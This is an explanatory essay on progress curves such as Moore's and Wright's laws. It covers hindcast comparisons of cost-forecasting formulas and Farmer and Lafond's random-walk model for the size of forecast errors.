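# How predictable is technological progress? Progress curves and the accuracy of extrapolated trends

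## Measuring technological progress: unit cost, Moore's law and Wright's law

A progress curve is a formula that relates the cost of a technology to time, to the total amount produced so far, or to both. Engineers began drawing such curves for aircraft in the 1920s, and forecasters now use them for solar panels, computer chips, chemicals and many other technologies. These forecasts can matter a great deal. For example, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues point out in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) that the estimated cost of meeting a climate target depends heavily on assumptions about future technology.

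Costs change very differently from one technology to another. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared three long, inflation-adjusted price histories from the energy industry. The price of coal in the United States has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years and is now roughly what it was in 1890. Electricity from US nuclear plants became two to three times more expensive. Solar panels fell from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013 (both in 2013 dollars), a factor of about 2,330. These figures exclude a good part of the cost of a power system, such as the coal plant itself or the mounting and wiring of the panels.

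In theory, coal prices should wander without a trend. Coal is a traded commodity, so if everyone could see that it was about to get cheaper, traders would sell now and the price would drop at once. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) makes this argument, and its US data from 1882 to 2006 are consistent with it. The cost of building a coal plant, however, fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off, partly because plants had to add pollution controls. A forecaster in 1970 who extrapolated from almost seventy years of falling costs would have got the direction wrong. Expert forecasts can also be badly wrong. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear costs were consistently too low, by a factor of roughly three, for several decades.

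### What unit cost measures, and what it misses

Unit cost means the inflation-adjusted cost or price of one unit of a technology, such as a watt of solar module or a tonne of aluminium. It is useful because it is available for very different products, so researchers can include both beer and computer memory in the same test. Nagy and colleagues used it for 62 technologies but openly acknowledged that it is crude. A computer's speed, storage, size and even looks also matter, and buyers may care more about price in one decade than in the next.

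Unit cost can be misleading when the quality of the unit changes. A transistor inside a modern chip and a separate transistor from decades ago each count as one transistor, though they perform quite differently. Television sets have improved so much that the price of a television understates the progress. Economists have ways to correct for quality, but these need extra data, and Farmer and Lafond judged the work prohibitive for a collection as varied as theirs. Unit cost can mislead even for electricity, where the kilowatt-hour stays the same. Making power plants cleaner and safer raises the recorded cost of electricity, but the record doesn't include the benefit of cleaner air.

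Prices also differ from costs, because a price includes the seller's margin, and both differ from the labour that goes into a product. Measured progress therefore depends on which of these is used. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* reconstructs the wartime record of Boeing's main plant in Seattle, which built the B-17 bomber. The labour in one airframe fell by 89%, from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 hours in August 1944. The price that the government paid fell by 40%, from $242,200 for the first plane of the production version to $144,824 for the last. Materials made up most of the cost, and the later planes carried more armament.

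Farmer and Lafond argue that such flaws mostly add noise, so better data would make the forecasts more accurate. That seems right for random errors, but it would be wrong if whoever compiled a series had smoothed over gaps, because the smoothing would make past progress look more regular than it was.

### The two laws

Moore's law, in its generalised form, holds that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

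cost = p₀ · exp(μt)

Here p₀ is the cost in the starting year, t is the number of years since then, and μ, the drift, is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost. The drift is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimate μ = −0.10. The cost then falls by about 9.5% a year, since exp(−0.10) = 0.905, and halves about every seven years (0.693/0.10). They estimate −0.50 for transistors, a fall of 39% a year, and −0.02 for US milk, whose cost would take 35 years to halve at that rate.

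Wright's law replaces the calendar with cumulative production, meaning everything produced up to a given date:

cost = a · (cumulative production)^ω

The constant a is the cost of the first unit, and the exponent ω sets how fast cost falls as production accumulates. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^ω. With ω = −0.38 that factor is 0.77, so cost falls by about 23% per doubling, which is called the learning rate. If the 1,000th unit costs $100, the 2,000th costs $77, the 4,000th $59 and the 8,000th $45. For labour hours on the B-17, Mishina found an exponent of −0.472, which gives a learning rate of 27.9%. Older industrial writing instead gives the percentage that remains after each doubling. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) describes an "80% curve" for aircraft assembly, in which the eighth plane needs 80% of the labour of the fourth, so the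 learning rate is 20%.

The two laws predict different costs when cumulative output doesn't grow at a steady percentage rate. Suppose a factory has made 1,000 units and continues to make 1,000 a year. Its cumulative output doubles after one year, again after two more, and again after another four. Under Wright's law, its unit cost therefore falls more and more slowly, and stops falling if the factory shuts. Moore's law has no term for output, research or money, so under it the cost falls by the same percentage every year whatever the factory does.

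Moore's law predicts cost from the date, while Wright's law predicts it from cumulative production. Using Wright's law to forecast cost in 2035 therefore also requires a forecast of production up to 2035. Neither formula shows whether production causes costs to fall, and there are alternatives to both, including one that uses annual output instead of the cumulative total.

### Origins

T. P. Wright was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, an American aircraft maker. He began studying how cost varies with quantity in 1922, according to Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, and published in 1936. When he plotted cost against each airplane's sequence number, the curve became a straight line on logarithmic scales. His evidence was thin. Mishina notes that one series stopped short of 150 planes and another short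 of 40. Wright's formula described the average labour cost of all planes built so far, whereas later analysts, starting with J. R. Crawford, applied it to each successive plane. The name "learning curve" came from others, and Wright took care not to use it for these results, according to Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*. Thompson adds that the idea of organisations learning in this way had been prominent in military procurement for at least a decade before 1936.

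The economist Armen Alchian made an early test of whether progress curves could predict labour requirements. *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production* (Alchian, 1963) was complete by 1949. Alchian wrote it for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, and the data were classified. The study covered 22 airframe factories. Colasuonno reports that an industry-wide curve, or one for a general type such as bombers, missed the labour needed for the first 1,000 aircraft by 25% on average. A curve fitted to the manufacturer's own past performance, which one would expect to be the best guide available, did only slightly better, missing by about 22%.

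In the 1960s the idea spread well beyond aircraft. *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (Arrow 1971, first published in 1962) brought it into the theory of economic growth. Arrow started from the finding that growth in capital per worker alone cannot explain growth in income per head. Many researchers have since argued that production itself generates improvements.

Moore's law began separately from Wright's, as a forecast of chip complexity. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Gordon Moore, then head of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five points showing the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest, for chips developed between 1959 and 1964. The number was doubling every year, and Moore extended the line ten years, to 65,000 components in 1975. Other researchers later found roughly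 exponential improvement in hard drives, and then in products unrelated to computing, which led to the general form of Moore's law, about cost.

In 1966 the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, extended Wright's relation from labour hours to total cost and called it the "experience curve". Its founder, Henderson, described the evidence in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*. After inflation, some semiconductor prices fell by about 25% with each doubling of the industry's cumulative output. Others stayed flat in current dollars for long periods before declining steeply, so a forecast extrapolated from the flat period would have missed the decline. Henderson nevertheless called the effect universal and treated its absence as almost a sign of mismanagement. This makes the claim hard to test, because any exception can be blamed on the managers.

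### Why logarithms, and why a good fit proves little

Taking logarithms turns both laws into straight lines:

log cost = log p₀ + μt

log cost = log a + ω · log(cumulative production)

The forecaster wants the slope of the line, which ordinary regression can estimate. Taking logarithms also expresses errors as ratios. If a module turns out to cost $1, forecasts of $2 and $0.50 are each wrong by a factor of two, and their logarithmic errors are the same size. This lets researchers compare errors for a product that costs thousands of dollars with errors for one that costs cents. But on a chart that spans a thousandfold fall in cost, an error of a factor of two looks small.

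Charts of this kind usually come with an R², the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for, and it is often above 0.9. A high R² is weak evidence that the line will predict future costs. The slope is chosen to fit all the data, so a close match is partly a product of the method. Cumulative production also can only go up, so any cost that has mostly gone down will line up against it fairly well, even if the two are unrelated. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, looked for signs of spurious fits in data on 51 products and technologies. They used a standard diagnostic that checks whether a line misses in the same direction for years on end, and in about half of the cases it indicated that the fit might be spurious.

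Wright's law fits the 40 months of labour data for the B-17 with an R² of 0.92. But between August and December 1944, as Boeing cut back production, the hours per airframe rose from 15,316 to 21,357. Wright's law with a negative exponent cannot produce a rise, because cumulative output never shrinks, so a projection from August would have been wrong about the direction of the change as well as the amount.

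Adding variables to a formula tends to improve its fit to past data but can make its forecasts much worse. Nagy and colleagues tried a formula by the economist William Nordhaus that combines time and cumulative production. It fit past data well but made such large and erratic errors on new data that they dropped it from their comparison. The improvement curves used by defence cost analysts can also forecast poorly. Johnstone (2022), in *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves*, quotes a 2008 study by Fox and colleagues, who found that the curves do not necessarily give reliable forecasts of labour hours even when a nearly identical product is made in large lots in a single factory without a break.

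### Hindcasting

The remedy is to test a forecasting rule on data that were not used to fit it. In hindcasting, the researcher picks a past date, makes a forecast with only the data available then, and compares it with what happened.

Suppose a hypothetical device cost $100 in 2000, $80 in 2001, $64 in 2002, $60 in 2003, $57 in 2004 and $54 in 2005. A straight line through the logarithms of all six costs has an R² of 0.89 and shows a decline of about 11% a year, which looks like a good fit. But a forecaster during those years would have had only the costs up to that point. Using a simple version of Moore's law, the forecaster would take the average change in log cost over the latest two years and extend it from the latest cost.

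| Forecast made in | Assumed yearly fall | For 2003 | For 2004 | For 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 20% | $51 | $41 | $33 |
| 2003 | 13% | – | $52 | $45 |
| 2004 | 6% | – | – | $54 |
| Actual cost | – | $60 | $57 | $54 |

A forecast made in 2002 for 2005 would have been 39% too low. The R² does not reflect this error, because the regression line was fitted to data that included the slowdown after 2002. The one-year-ahead forecasts are more accurate, with errors of 15%, 9% and less than 1%.

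Six years of data yield three forecasts at a horizon of one year, two at two years and only one at three years. All three forecasts from 2002 also go wrong because of the same slowdown, so they amount to much less than three separate tests. Real records have the same problems. Farmer and Lafond pool the errors from dozens of technologies before drawing conclusions, because many of the series they collected cover only 15 or 20 years.

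Forecasting costs with Wright's law requires a figure for future production. In their hindcasts, Lafond and colleagues use the true figure, which a real forecaster would not have known. The hindcasts therefore test the link between output and cost, but exclude any error a forecaster would have made in predicting output.

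## Six laws tested against each other: Nagy and colleagues, 2013

By the 2000s researchers had proposed several progress curves but had rarely compared them on the same data. Nagy and colleagues ran hindcasts for 62 technologies with six of them, in what they describe as the first statistically rigorous comparison. The choice of formula can matter for policy. According to Farmer's 2014 lecture slides, *An evolutionary view of technological progress*, investing in a technology can play a key role in reducing its cost if Wright's law is correct, but makes no difference if Moore's law is correct.

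### The six formulas

All six formulas predict the logarithm of unit cost. In the table, t is the year, q is that year's output, and x is cumulative production up to and including that year. Regression on each technology's past data gives estimates of its constants a, b and c. Each formula also has a noise term, which the table omits.

| Law | Log of unit cost | Source of progress |
|---|---|---|
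| Moore | a·t + b | Time |
| Wright | a·log x + b | Experience |
| Wright, lagged one year | a·log(x − q) + b | Experience up to the end of last year |
| Goddard | a·log q + b | Economies of scale |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | a·log q + c·log(x − q) + b | Scale and experience |
| Nordhaus | a·t + c·log x + b | Time and experience |

Under Wright's law, cumulative production represents all the effort that has gone into a technology, and knowledge builds up without loss. So a factory that closed for five years would reopen at the same production cost as before.

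Goddard (1982), in *Debunking the Learning Curve*, attributed falling costs to the scale of production instead. Growing annual demand gives a manufacturer the opportunity and the money to mechanise and build larger batch facilities, and without growth these investments largely stop. Goddard also showed that every well-behaved learning curve has a matching relationship between unit cost and annual output, so a good fit to cumulative production doesn't rule out economies of scale as the real cause.

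Goddard's law predicts that a factory's unit cost will not fall if its output stays constant, and will rise if its output halves. Labour hours per B-17 rose in this way when Boeing cut production in late 1944.

Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied a large producer of speciality chemicals. Their formula combines Goddard's law with the lagged form of Wright's. According to Lafond and colleagues, they argued that costs fall with experience because past production leads a firm to expect more production in future, which makes research more worthwhile. The formula has no term for research, so how well it forecasts is only weak evidence for or against that explanation.

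Nordhaus combined time with cumulative production, but he was wary of learning curves. In *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2009), he warned that estimated learning rates tend to be too high and depend on how the analyst specifies the model. A computer model that looks for the cheapest mix of technologies would then be biased towards those whose learning rates had been overestimated.

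### The data

Nagy and colleagues gathered their data from research articles, government reports and market research, and put them online in the Performance Curve Database. They included any series they could find that had figures for both cost (or price) and production for at least ten years without a gap, as long as the unit kept the same function throughout. The series cover 10 to 39 years. Most are for chemicals, hardware or energy, and the longest are for aluminium, magnesium, transistors and DRAM, a type of computer memory.

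Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that the data almost certainly contain significant errors, but argue that with many independent series the biases should be random rather than systematic. That is reasonable for measurement errors, but not for bias in which technologies have data at all. Nordhaus made this point when the study came out, in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*: "History is written only about the victors." A technology that fails in the market seldom leaves ten years of prices and production figures. The results therefore apply to technologies that have already survived for a while, and are much less informative about very young ones.

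The data may also be biased towards Wright's law. Lafond and colleagues, who used mostly the same database, note that it consists of experience curves from the literature and is not a representative sample. Researchers who plot cost against production and find no pattern have less reason to publish. Many of the chemical series come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, the firm that promoted the experience curve. These series also end before the oil shocks of the 1970s, which would have been a harder test.

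### From forecasts to comparable errors

For each starting date, Nagy and colleagues fitted each formula by least squares to all the earlier data and then forecast the cost in every later year of the series. Each forecast has an error:

error = log(actual cost) − log(forecast cost)

These logarithms are in base ten, unlike the natural logarithms in the definition of drift. A figure caption in the paper describes an error of 0.5 as a forecast three times the actual cost, which matches base ten because 10^0.5 is about 3.2. An error of 0.3 means a factor of two, and an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

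The test produced 37,745 errors, 7,549 for each of the five formulas that remained after Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's. A simple average of each formula's errors would be hard to interpret, because long-range forecasts tend to miss by more than short-range ones and only the long series supply them. The long series also dominate the total, since ten years contain 45 pairs of an earlier and a later year, while 39 years contain 741. Errors from overlapping forecasts also tend to be correlated, as in the earlier example.

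Nagy and colleagues therefore built a statistical model of the errors themselves. It ignores the direction of each error, takes the square root of its size, and treats the result as a straight line in the horizon τ:

√|error| = (α + α′) + (β + β′)·τ + noise

Each law has its own intercept α and slope β. A low intercept means good short-range forecasts, and a low slope means errors grow slowly with the horizon. Each technology has adjustments α′ and β′, which are the same for all the laws, so an erratic technology doesn't put any one law at a disadvantage. The noise grows with the expected error and is more similar between forecasts whose starting and target years are close.

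Fitting a separate line for every combination of technology and law would take 620 parameters (62 × 5 × 2). Nagy and colleagues instead treat each technology's adjustments as random draws from a two-dimensional bell curve, whose shape takes three numbers to describe. Their whole model has 16 parameters. The assumption seems to fit, since all but one of the 62 technologies fall inside the region that should contain 95% of them.

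Nagy and colleagues had no theoretical reason for using the square root. They tried a range of power transformations and chose the one that made the straight line fit best. The model is therefore a useful summary of errors over the horizons in the data, but a poor basis for estimating the size of errors over fifty years. Because it ignores the direction of errors, it also can't show whether a law tends to forecast costs too high or too low.

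### How large the errors were

The five laws performed much alike, with intercepts between 0.16 and 0.19 and slopes between 0.024 and 0.028. Nagy and colleagues summarise the slopes as growth in the root error of about 2.5% a year. This figure is an increase of 0.025 a year in the square root of a base-ten logarithm, so it has to be converted back and does not mean an error of 25% after ten years.

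With an intercept of 0.175 and a slope of 0.025, the expected root error at ten years is 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425. Its square is 0.18, and 10^0.18 is 1.5, so a typical ten-year forecast misses by a factor of about 1.5. If the actual cost is $100, the forecast might have been $150 or $66. At twenty years the root error is 0.675 and the factor is about 2.9, so the forecast might have been $290 or $35. At one year the typical miss is about 10%. These typical misses are roughly medians. If the log errors follow a bell curve, about half of all forecasts miss by more.

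Whether these errors are large depends on how fast the technology improves. If costs fall by 10% a year, they fall by a factor of 2.9 in ten years and 8.2 in twenty, so a forecast with a typical error would still be informative. If they fall by 2% a year, they fall by a factor of only 1.5 in twenty years, and a typical error would be much larger than the change. Nagy and colleagues didn't include a forecast of no change among their six formulas, though it would have been a useful baseline for technologies that improve slowly.

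The size of the errors varied by technology. The intercepts for individual technologies ranged from about 0.10 below the average to 0.17 above it, and the slopes from 0.018 below to 0.015 above. Both ranges are eight or nine times as wide as those for the laws. The next table shows the effect of the differences in slope, with the intercept held at 0.175.

| Slope of the root error | Typical miss at 10 years | Typical miss at 20 years |
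|---|---|---|
| Lowest among the laws (0.024) | factor of 1.5 | factor of 2.7 |
| Highest among the laws (0.028) | factor of 1.6 | factor of 3.5 |
| Lowest among the technologies (0.007) | factor of 1.15 | factor of 1.3 |
| Highest among the technologies (0.040) | factor of 2.1 | factor of 8.9 |

So a forecaster judging how far to trust a projection should pay more attention to the technology than to the choice of law. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium had some of the most accurate forecasts, but some of these were easy to forecast because their costs hardly changed. Lafond and colleagues later estimated that sodium and aluminium got cheaper by only about 1.5% a year or less, and beer by about 3.5%.

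### The ranking

Wright's law made the best forecasts overall, with Moore's law close behind. Nagy and colleagues compared the laws in pairs, testing at the 5% level whether their intercepts and slopes differed. Goddard's intercept was significantly higher than all the others, so its forecasts were worse at short horizons. The slope for Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen was significantly higher than those for Wright, lagged Wright and Goddard, so its forecasts were worse at long horizons. Moore's slope was higher than Wright's, with borderline significance.

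That borderline result is weak evidence for preferring Wright's law. Five laws make ten pairs, and with two comparisons per pair, we would expect one of the twenty to reach the 5% level by chance. However, the tests may understate the evidence for differences between laws, because the error model treats the noise for different laws as independent, while Nagy and colleagues observed that the laws' errors are correlated. When two laws' errors are correlated, a small but consistent difference between them is stronger evidence than the model implies.

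Nagy and colleagues drew two conclusions from the results for Goddard's law. Because it did worse at short horizons, they argued that cumulative production must contain information that annual production lacks, which suggests that learning matters as well as scale. Because it wasn't much worse, they concluded that economies of scale are probably important too. I don't think the forecasts firmly support either conclusion.

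Annual output fluctuates more than cumulative output. For magnesium, Lafond and colleagues found that yearly changes in log output had a standard deviation of 0.63, against 0.21 for cumulative output. Forecasts from Goddard's law would swing with these fluctuations, which alone could make them inaccurate over short ranges, even if learning played no part. Production rarely fell much in these data, and Nagy and colleagues say that such falls would have been a better test of Goddard's law.

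### Why the larger formulas did worse

The two formulas that combine different explanations forecast poorly, though they might seem the most realistic. Nagy and colleagues say Nordhaus's formula fails on new data because it overfits, meaning it is flexible enough to match chance patterns in the past data that won't recur.

A hypothetical technology shows how this can happen. Suppose its log cost has fallen by 0.10 a year while the log of cumulative production has risen by 0.20 a year (both in natural logarithms). Nordhaus's formula can account for this history in many ways, including these:

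- Time lowers log cost by 0.10 a year, and production has no effect.
- Time has no effect, and production has an exponent of −0.5.
- Time raises log cost by 0.10 a year, and production has an exponent of −1.

All three match the past perfectly. If growth in cumulative production then slowed to 0.10 a year, over the next ten years a cost of $100 would fall to $37 in the first case and $61 in the second, and would stay at $100 in the third. Real data are never this smooth, so least squares does give a single combination. But it finds that combination by matching small irregularities, so a few odd years can determine the long-range forecast.

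Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's formula has a milder form of the problem. It also has three constants, and annual and cumulative production usually rise together, but annual production fluctuates enough to make the effects of the two somewhat easier to separate. Nagy and colleagues believe that the extra constant explains the formula's poor results at long horizons. With only 10 or 20 years of data, a formula can be closer to the truth and still forecast worse, because there are too few data to estimate its constants. The ranking is therefore a much better guide to which formula to use on short records than to what makes costs fall.

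### Known output and the starting point

Nagy and colleagues gave every formula that uses production the actual future production figures, as Lafond and colleagues later did. Wright's law narrowly beat Moore's, but this therefore doesn't show that Wright's law would have made better forecasts in practice, when future production is unknown. Goddard's law had the same advantage and still did worse than Moore's at short horizons.

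Other tests that used the true future output to make forecasts have given different results. Lafond and colleagues report that a 2008 study by Alberth found Wright's law far better than a time trend. Alberth measured horizons in doublings of cumulative production rather than years, which may explain part of the difference. In 2014 slides, Farmer used hindcasts for 48 technologies to conclude that Wright's law was better at long horizons. Lafond, Farmer and others were more cautious in 2017, when they published results for 51 technologies. They found Wright's law only slightly ahead and put little weight on its lead at the longest horizons, where they had few forecasts. Forecasts from the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, mainly because cumulative production tends to grow at a steady rate.

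The 2013 forecasts also started from the fitted line, not from the latest cost. In the earlier example, the hypothetical device's cost fell from $100 in 2000 to $54 in 2005. The regression line through all six years falls by 11% a year and reaches $50 in 2005, which is below the actual cost because the decline had recently slowed. Extending the line gives a forecast of about $44.50 for 2006, an 18% drop from the actual 2005 cost. Applying the same 11% to the latest cost gives $48. The paper's solar forecast begins with a similar sudden drop, because solar costs had recently risen above their trend.

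Nagy and colleagues knew they could start each forecast from the latest cost, but they kept to the fitted line because earlier researchers had presented the laws that way and because it gave more stable errors. This choice helps to explain why all five laws had a sizeable error even at the shortest horizons. Farmer and Lafond later criticised it, noting that the short-term forecasts were less accurate on average and that pooling errors from different horizons had required ad hoc assumptions. In their own work, they started each forecast from the latest cost and treated every shock as permanent.

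## How forecast errors should grow: the random-walk model

A forecast should start from the latest cost if shocks to the cost last, and from the fitted line if they fade. Suppose a technology has been getting cheaper by about 10% a year until a material shortage or a new safety rule raises its cost. The cost may return to its old path once a shortage ends, but a safety rule usually stays, so the cost would more likely resume its decline from a higher level. Farmer and Lafond assumed that every shock lasts and derived how large forecast errors should be at each horizon, so that a forecast can come with a margin of error.

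### Two readings of a noisy trend

Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of cost in year t, and μ the drift. In the first reading, which statisticians call trend-stationary, costs scatter around a fixed line:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

The noise e(t) lasts for one year only, so a high cost this year doesn't change the forecast for later years. The alternative is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

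Here each year's cost starts from last year's, and then adds the drift and a random shock n(t). Nothing later undoes the shock, so the shocks accumulate:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)

Noise can make the two formulas give quite different forecasts, although both reduce to Moore's law without it. A hypothetical device has a known drift of −0.10. It costs $100 in year 0, $90 in year 1, $82 in year 2 and $74 in year 3, exactly on trend. In year 4 it should cost $67, but a shock of +0.20 raises the cost to $82.

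| Forecast made in year 4 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs return to the fixed line | $61 | $41 | $25 |
| Random walk with drift | $74 | $50 | $30 |

If the cost varies around a fixed line, it should fall by 26% in the next year, as the bad year's increase disappears. If it follows a random walk, it should fall by the usual 9.5%, and every later forecast is 22% higher than the fixed line.

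The two readings differ even more in how uncertain the forecasts are. If the forecaster knew the drift exactly, the only error in a fixed-line forecast would be the noise in the target year. A forecast for fifty years ahead would then be as accurate as one for next year, which is hard to believe of any technology. Under the random walk with a known drift, the error variance grows in proportion to the horizon. *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals* (Sampson, 1991) showed that when the drift has to be estimated, the variance grows with the square of the horizon under both readings.

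With 34 yearly costs and noise of the same size, the standard error of the estimated slope is about ten times larger if costs follow a random walk than if they scatter around a fixed line. A forecaster who wrongly assumes a fixed line will therefore be far too confident about the distant future.

Statisticians use unit-root tests to tell the two kinds of series apart. Diebold studied whether economic forecasters should always work with yearly changes, never do so, or run such a test first, and found that testing first can improve forecasts. But most records of technology costs are much too short for the tests to work well. Farmer and Lafond instead judged the random walk by its forecasts, which were better than those of several alternatives. Lafond and colleagues also preferred to work with yearly changes, partly on theoretical grounds. They thought it more reasonable to assume that growth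 in experience produces progress than that a given level of experience always corresponds to the same cost.

Some costs do return to an average. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, used Farmer and Lafond's method to put error ranges around forecasts for solar and wind power. But they found that when a country's balance-of-system costs (everything in the initial investment except the solar module or wind turbine) are unusually high or low, they tend to move back towards the global average. For solar, about 85% of the gap remains after one year and 44% after five.

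For wind, even the global average of these costs has no long-term trend, and only about half of a deviation remains after a year. The variance of a ten-year forecast error is then about 1.3 times the variance of one year's shock. A random walk with the same shocks would put it at ten times, which greatly overstates the uncertainty. Whether shocks last depends on the cost, so treating them all as permanent is a simplification.

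### Deriving the error formula

Farmer and Lafond's forecast is today's log cost plus the estimated drift times the horizon τ:

forecast = y(t) + μ̂τ

The hat on μ̂ marks an estimate. It is the average of the latest m yearly changes in log cost, and because the costs in between cancel out, it depends only on the first and last costs in the window:

μ̂ = [y(t) − y(t − m)] / m

In the example above, suppose the forecaster doesn't know the drift and must estimate it from only the five costs from year 0 to year 4. The estimate is −0.05, half the true drift, because the window happens to end in a bad year. The forecast for year 9 is then $64, whereas the cost would be $50 if the true drift continued without further shocks. The bad year raises the forecast's starting point and makes its slope too shallow. Only the slope causes an error here, because the shock's effect on the cost level is permanent.

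The actual cost after τ years will be:

y(t + τ) = y(t) + μτ + the sum of the next τ shocks

Subtracting the forecast removes today's cost and leaves two sources of error:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks

Farmer and Lafond assume that the shocks are independent and follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation K, the volatility. The variance of the error then follows in three steps.

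1. Each future shock has variance K². Variances of independent shocks add, so τ of them have variance K²τ.
2. The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies any error in the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ² and gives K²τ²/m.
3. The drift estimate depends on past shocks and the rest of the error on future ones. They are independent, so their variances add.

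The result is:

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The K²τ part comes from future shocks and would remain even with unlimited past data. Good and bad years partly cancel, so the standard deviation it produces grows only with the square root of the horizon. The K²τ²/m part comes from error in the estimated drift. That error pushes the forecast further off in the same direction every year, so the standard deviation it produces is proportional to the horizon. The two parts are equal when the horizon equals the estimation window (τ = m), and at longer horizons the error in the drift matters more than future shocks.

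The next table gives the standard deviation of the error as a multiple of K.

| Yearly changes used to estimate drift | 1 year ahead | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.16 | 5.48 | 10.00 |
| 33 | 1.02 | 2.40 | 3.61 | 5.67 |
| Drift known exactly | 1.00 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 4.47 |

A longer record hardly improves the forecast for next year, but it nearly halves the error of a forecast twenty years ahead. This assumes that the drift stays the same throughout. If it has changed, the older data will bias the forecast.

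The amount of history needed to estimate the drift depends on how large the drift is compared with the volatility. Nau warns in *Notes on the random walk model* that the estimated drift is very sensitive to how much past data is used. When the drift is small relative to the yearly shocks, as with stock prices, it is very hard to estimate from any finite record. Farmer and Lafond's figures for solar modules are a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, so the drift reaches twice its standard error after nine yearly changes. For primary aluminium, whose costs fall much more slowly, this takes more than fifty.

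The forecast is the median cost, so the actual cost is equally likely to be above or below it. The average possible cost is higher, because the actual cost can be many times the forecast but can never fall below zero. This can matter to a planner who has to budget for the average.

### Estimating the volatility

The forecaster doesn't know K either, and has to estimate it from the same m changes:

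K̂² = the sum of (yearly change − μ̂)² / (m − 1)

If the past few years happened to be calm, the estimate K̂ will be too low, and an ordinary shock will look unusually large. Errors divided by K̂ are therefore extreme more often than they would be under a bell curve.

Statisticians know the exact shape. The error divided by its true standard deviation follows a standard bell curve. The estimated variance, scaled as (m − 1)K̂²/K², follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Because the two are independent, dividing the error by the estimated K instead of the true one gives a Student t distribution, again with m − 1 degrees of freedom:

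error / [K̂√(τ + τ²/m)] ~ t(m − 1)

With m = 5, a range that contains 95% of outcomes must extend 2.78 estimated standard deviations each way, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution. With m = 33 it must extend 2.04, so the difference from a normal distribution hardly matters.

The average squared error, in units of K̂², also grows:

expected squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first factor is 2 when m = 5, and 1.07 when m = 33. With only three yearly changes the variance would be infinite, so this calculation requires at least four.

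### Putting all technologies on one scale

The t distribution in this result depends on m but not on the technology or the horizon. Dividing by K̂ removes differences in volatility between technologies, and dividing by √(τ + τ²/m) removes the growth of errors with the horizon. If the model is right and every forecast uses the same m, all the rescaled errors should follow the same distribution.

For example, Farmer and Lafond estimate a volatility of 0.02 for milk and 0.24 for transistors. With m = 5, a cost one standard deviation above a ten-year forecast is 12% higher than forecast for milk and 3.7 times the forecast for transistors. For a one-year transistor forecast, it is 30% higher. Judged by raw error, the milk forecast would look far better, but all three errors are typical for the technology's volatility and the forecast's horizon.

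Researchers can then pool the errors from many short records. But this relies on the strong assumption that all technologies follow the same kind of random process and differ only in drift and volatility. Pooling also doesn't make overlapping forecasts independent.

Farmer and Lafond's simplest model predicts from its assumptions how forecast errors should grow. Unlike Nagy and colleagues' square-root rule, this prediction was not adjusted to match the forecast errors, so data can contradict it. Farmer and Lafond tested it on 53 technologies.

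### Shocks that carry over

The basic model assumes that each year's change is independent of the previous year's. In many records, however, successive changes tend to go in the same direction. Part of this pattern can come from how people record costs. Many yearly figures are annual averages, so if a cost jumps at midyear, half the jump shows up in that year's average and the other half in the next year's.

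To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond used an integrated moving average model, or IMA(1,1):

y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t − 1)

Here v(t) is a new shock with standard deviation σ, and θ, the autocorrelation parameter, is the fraction of the shock that is added again the following year. With θ = 0.63, a shock that raises log cost by 0.10 this year raises it by another 0.063 next year, and the total increase of 0.163 is permanent. The volatility K is still the standard deviation of yearly changes, so K² = (1 + θ²)σ².

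Farmer and Lafond kept the same simple forecast, so only the error needs a new calculation. It is again a sum of independent shocks, but with different weights:

- Each future shock has a weight of 1 + θ, except the last. That one has a weight of 1, because its carry-over comes after the target year.
- The current year's shock has a weight of θ − τ/m. Some of it will carry over into next year, but it has also distorted the estimated drift.
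- Earlier shocks in the window affect the error only through the drift. Each has a weight of −τ(1 + θ)/m.
- The shock from just before the window has a weight of −τθ/m, because its carry-over affects the window's first change.

Squaring the weights and adding them gives:

variance of the error = σ²A\*

A\* = −2θ + [1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²] × (τ + τ²/m)

When θ = 0, this is the earlier formula. When θ is positive, bad years tend to follow bad years, so good and bad years cancel less. This adds to the uncertainty about the future and makes the drift harder to estimate, so the range of likely costs several years ahead is wider even if yearly changes are no larger than before.

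For long horizons and long records, Lafond and colleagues approximate the variance as the earlier K²(τ + τ²/m) multiplied by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With θ = 0.63 this factor is 1.9, so the standard deviation is about 38% larger.

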